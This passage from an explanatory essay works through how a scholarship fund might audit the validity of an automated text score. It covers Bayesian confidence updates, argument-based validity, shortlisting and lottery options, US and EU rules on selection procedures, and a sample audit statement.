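Suppose the trustees start with even odds that the link is useful, and that a useful link passes a certain test 80 percent of the time while a useless one passes 30 percent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises their confidence from 50 to 73 percent. A second pass, on an independent test with the same pass rates, raises it to 88 percent. If the link fails the second test instead, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7 and lowers their confidence from 73 to 43 percent.

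Repeating a test with the same raters adds little evidence. If a useless link passed the first time because the raters like polished work, it will probably pass again. Suppose a link that has passed once would pass the repeat 95 percent of the time if it is useful and 90 percent of the time if it is useless. A second pass would then raise confidence that the link is useful from only 73 to 74 percent.

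For the same reason, a larger sample can raise confidence only so far. With 300 applicants and a pass mark of 0.20, a score whose true correlation with the ratings is 0.30 would pass about 97 percent of the time, and one whose true correlation is 0.10 would pass about 4 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a pass would give 96 percent confidence that the true correlation is 0.30. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the panel has a bias that would let a useless score pass, that confidence falls to 88 percent, and even an unlimited sample couldn't raise it above 91 percent. At that point, a test with different raters or a different method is more useful than additional applicants.

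The fund also has to count its failures, such as the text score's stronger correlation with fluency than with quality. If 40 percent of useful scores and 80 percent of useless ones would correlate more strongly with fluency, this result halves the odds that the score is useful, and confidence falls from 88 to 78 percent.

An auditor who reports only passes can make almost any score look good. A useless score that passes each test 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Someone who is 50 percent confident that a score is useful, and learns only that it passed at least one of the five, should raise that confidence to 55 percent. The audit should therefore list every test in advance.

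Sample sizes determine some of the pass rates, but the trustees have to guess the starting odds and the chance of a biased panel. They could reasonably start with lower odds for unsupervised statements than for supervised exercises, because a chatbot may have written the statements. A trustee who started at 10 percent would reach only 44 percent after the same two passes that brought the others to 88 percent. Writing the numbers down at least lets the trustees see where they disagree and check whether a different guess would change the decision.

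How confident users need to be that a score is useful depends on how much harm it would do if useless, compared with the good it would do if useful. If the harm would be nine times the good, they need to be more than 90 percent confident. If the two would be equal, anything above 50 percent is enough.

### The argument from score to decision

The American psychometrician Michael Kane developed a way to organise such evidence, known as argument-based validity. Someone who wants to use a test writes out every step from a person's performance to the decision, and then looks for evidence against each step. For the fund, the argument has four steps:

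1. Scoring: the software gives each statement the score that its rules call for.
2. Generalisation: the applicant would get a similar score for another statement.
3. Extrapolation: applicants with higher scores do better work.
4. Decision: giving scholarships to those applicants serves the fund's purpose better than the alternatives would.

The conclusion can't be more secure than the weakest assumption it needs. Suppose an argument needs five independent assumptions, four of them 95 percent likely to be true and one 50 percent likely. The chance that all five are true is 41 percent. Raising the four strong ones to 99 percent increases this only to 48 percent, while raising the weak one to 80 percent increases it to 65 percent.

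The poster for *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* gives the example of software that predicts "criminality" from photographs of faces. Facial features have no bearing on criminality, so the argument for using the software would fail even if its label measured criminality perfectly.

An institution can also strengthen its argument by claiming less. The fund could claim only that applicants with higher scores tend to do better work, which requires just the first three steps, and it has some evidence for each. Claiming that these 500 people should get the money also requires the fourth step, which is weaker because the length of a statement may predict quality almost as well as the software does.

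Critics of Kane's approach include Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores, whatever anyone does with the results. Their definition separates a question of fact from questions of policy, so an institution couldn't call a test valid just because it liked the consequences. But it doesn't help trustees decide what to do with a score that reflects quality only weakly. Under Kane's method, the institution writes its own argument and may leave out an awkward assumption, so the fund could ask a rejected applicant or an outside critic to look for missing steps.

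### One correlation, several uses

A score can be good enough for one use and much too weak for another. The table assumes normal distributions and a correlation of 0.375. "The best" means the 500 applicants who do the best work.

| Use of the text score | Result | Result of a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 5 percent | Finds 18 percent of the best | Finds 5 percent |
| Shortlist the top 20 percent | Keeps 47 percent of the best | Keeps 20 percent |
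| Drop the bottom half | Loses 20 percent of the best | Loses 50 percent |
| Drop the bottom 20 percent | Loses 4 percent of the best | Loses 20 percent |
| Choose between scores of 65 and 66 | Picks the better applicant 51 percent of the time | 50 percent |

Dropping the bottom fifth is fairly safe because only an unusually large error would put an excellent applicant there. But winning a scholarship by rank takes a score of about 66, and most excellent applicants fall short of that. Differences between individual scores mean very little. Even when two applicants are 10 points apart, the higher scorer does better work only 61 percent of the time.

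The safest use also saves the least work. If the fund drops 2,000 people, experts still have to look at 8,000 portfolios. The fund will also have dropped about 20 of the best 500 people without anyone seeing their work.

A use that looks safe overall may be less safe for one group. Suppose applicants who write in a second language lose 4 points for equally good work. Dropping the bottom 20 percent of the pool then removes about 33 percent of these applicants, including about 10 percent of the best among them instead of 4 percent.

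### Options when the link is weak

If the software predicts the wrong thing well, the fund can change the label and train it to predict something else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* mentions software that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to look for benefit fraud. The software's label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so it also counted honest mistakes. A label based on investigators' findings of intent would be closer to fraud, but it would cost more and exist only for investigated claims. The fund could replace its readers' marks with the panel's ratings, but 300 ratings are too few to train a new model from scratch, so it would have to collect them for several years.

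**Combine measures.** If two measures each correlate at ρ with quality and at s with each other, their sum correlates with quality at

ρ√(2/(1 + s)).

Adding a measure as good as the text score raises the correlation from 0.375 to 0.47 if the two measures correlate at 0.3, but only to 0.38 if they correlate at 0.9. A short supervised exercise would add more than a second program that scores the same statement, which would probably be of little use.

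The fund could use the score to shortlist 2,000 applicants, then have one expert rate each person's work without seeing the score. The table below compares this option with others that also fund 500 people, assuming that a rating takes an hour and that experts agree as closely as the panel did.

| Method | Expert hours | Winners' average quality, in standard deviations above the pool |
|---|---|---|
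| Fund the 500 highest scores | 0 | 0.77 |
| Draw lots among scores of 64 to 68 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Draw lots among the top 2,000 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Shortlist 2,000 by score, then one expert each | 2,000 | 1.23 |
| One expert for every applicant | 10,000 | 1.25 |

The shortlist achieves nearly as much as having an expert look at everybody, with a fifth of the work. The winners would include about 150 of the best 500 applicants, compared with about 90 if the fund used the score alone. But experts would never review about 265 of the best 500, so the fund should lengthen the shortlist if it can afford to.

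The second method in the table draws lots among near-equals. Everyone who scores above 68 wins, which fills about 360 places, and the fund draws the other 140 winners from the roughly 450 people who score between 64 and 68. This hardly lowers quality, and it is more honest than a strict cut-off at 66, which implies more precision than the score has. The wider lottery lowers quality more and makes sense mainly as a defence against gaming.

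The fund should use human judgment and audit that too. One expert's rating correlates at only about 0.61 with the average a very large panel would give, and replacing software with people nobody checks would only make the errors harder to find. The fund should therefore have a second expert rate a random tenth of the portfolios and compare the ratings by group.

Some scores aren't worth keeping. St George's medical school in London withdrew an admissions program that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Darmon and colleagues at Meta describe six uses of their software for checking proxies. Teams found an acceptable proxy in four and rejected every candidate in the other two. One of those rejections kept the company from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. The fund should stop using the text score if it can't clearly outperform the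 length of the statement, because software that adds nothing still costs money and makes decisions seem more objective than they are.

### What the law requires

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which require American employers to provide evidence that a selection procedure is valid only if it has an adverse impact on people of some race, sex or ethnic group. As a rule of thumb, a procedure has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If one group's rate is 10 percent and another's is 7 percent, the ratio is 0.7, so the employer normally has to justify the procedure.

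An employer can validate a test with any of three kinds of study. A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with job performance. A content study shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job. The employer should also look for equally valid alternatives with less adverse impact.

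Several details of the Guidelines match what an audit would recommend. Evidence that is good enough for a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking, as the fund's figures of 18 percent and 4 percent illustrate. If managers' unscored judgments have an adverse impact, the employer should remove that impact, turn the judgments into a scored procedure and validate it, or find another lawful justification. The Guidelines set no date on which a validity study expires, but changes in the job or the labour market count against an old one.

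These rules may soon disappear, because the US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The opinion also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. Under its reading of the law, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

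The complaint about cost is partly valid, particularly for small employers. But a legal presumption determines who has to prove what in court, and it isn't evidence that a particular score predicts performance. For example, tailored cover letters would have seemed a rational basis for hiring both before and after chatbots made them nearly worthless.

The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had asked for it, and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the commission planned to issue a final rule rescinding its version of the Guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The commission has since sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*,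 but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Even after a rescission, workers could still sue under the statute, and employers would still have to defend procedures with unequal results, though with less official guidance on how to do it.

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in effect since July 2023 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). According to testimony by the city's enforcement commissioner, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and must publish information about the audit (Mayuga, 2025, in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce and Introduction 1066*). The audit compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require the audit to show that the tool predicts anything, and it sets no pass mark.

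A lottery would do very well in an audit of selection rates, because it selects every group at about the same rate, while a valid test could do badly if groups differ in the skill it measures. Selection rates are therefore not evidence about the link, but they are still worth publishing because a large gap is a good reason to investigate.

Pooled results can hide gaps between groups in individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications for 1,700 jobs at 150 employers, all screened by one company's software. The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations. When they examined each job separately, they found that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for a job where their group's recommendation rate fell below the four-fifths threshold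 for adverse impact.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) with the example of software that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of White applicants for finance jobs. If half of each group applies for each kind of job, both groups have an overall rate of 40 percent, though Black applicants for finance jobs are half as likely to be recommended as White ones. These rates don't show whether the people recommended were better at the jobs, which would require evidence about performance.

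The city has also struggled to enforce its law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

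The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a check on proxies. It classes software that decides on hiring or on admission to education as high-risk. Developers of such software must examine their data for bias, state how accurate the system is, set out their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure and represent, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act doesn't set a minimum correlation between a proxy and its target, so a developer could report high accuracy in predicting a label that measures the target poorly. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and admissions, so institutions need to check which date applies.

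| Rule | What it asks for | How a useless score could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Validity evidence if selection rates differ too much | By selecting every group at similar rates |
| Local Law 144 | A yearly audit of selection rates, made public | By having the audit and publishing the results |
| EU AI Act | Documented data, assumptions, accuracy and human oversight | By accurately predicting a poor label |

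The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of educators and psychologists last revised in 2014, tie validity to each proposed use of a score. Under the Standards, a testing company that recommends a new use should provide evidence for it. The Standards aren't law, though courts and regulators have drawn on earlier editions.

The fund isn't hiring anyone, so neither set of American employment rules applies to it. A private scholarship also isn't clearly on the EU's high-risk list. The fund can still publish the kind of statement a careful regulator would want to see.

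### The fund's audit statement

The statement should fit on one page and make sense to an applicant. The fund's trustees sign it before the next round opens.

| | Audit of the text score |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which 500 of 10,000 applicants receive scholarships |
| Target | Quality of work finished by the closing date, judged by published criteria |
| What the score predicts | The marks our readers gave to written statements in earlier years |
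| How we tested it | We drew 300 applicants at random and gave them a supervised task. Three experts rated the results without seeing the scores |
| Main result | A correlation of 0.30, or 0.375 after correction for noise in the ratings (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.50) |
| Comparison with a simple rule | The length of the statement reaches 0.30 after correction. The difference could be due to chance |
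| What else the score measures | Fluency, more strongly than quality. Confident wording adds about 6 points, while second place instead of thirty-eighth in a competition adds 1 |
| What we don't know | How well the task reflects finished work, and whether applicants who write in a second language lose up to 3 points |
| Our confidence | About 78 percent that the score is useful, starting from even odds and including some estimates of our own |
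| Permitted use | Choosing 2,000 applicants whose work an expert will rate without seeing the score |
| Uses we rule out | Choosing winners by score alone, comparing two applicants with similar scores, judging whether a writing workshop has improved anyone's work |
| Known cost | About 265 of the 500 best applicants will miss the shortlist |
| Expiry | After one year, or sooner if the software changes or a monitoring limit is crossed |
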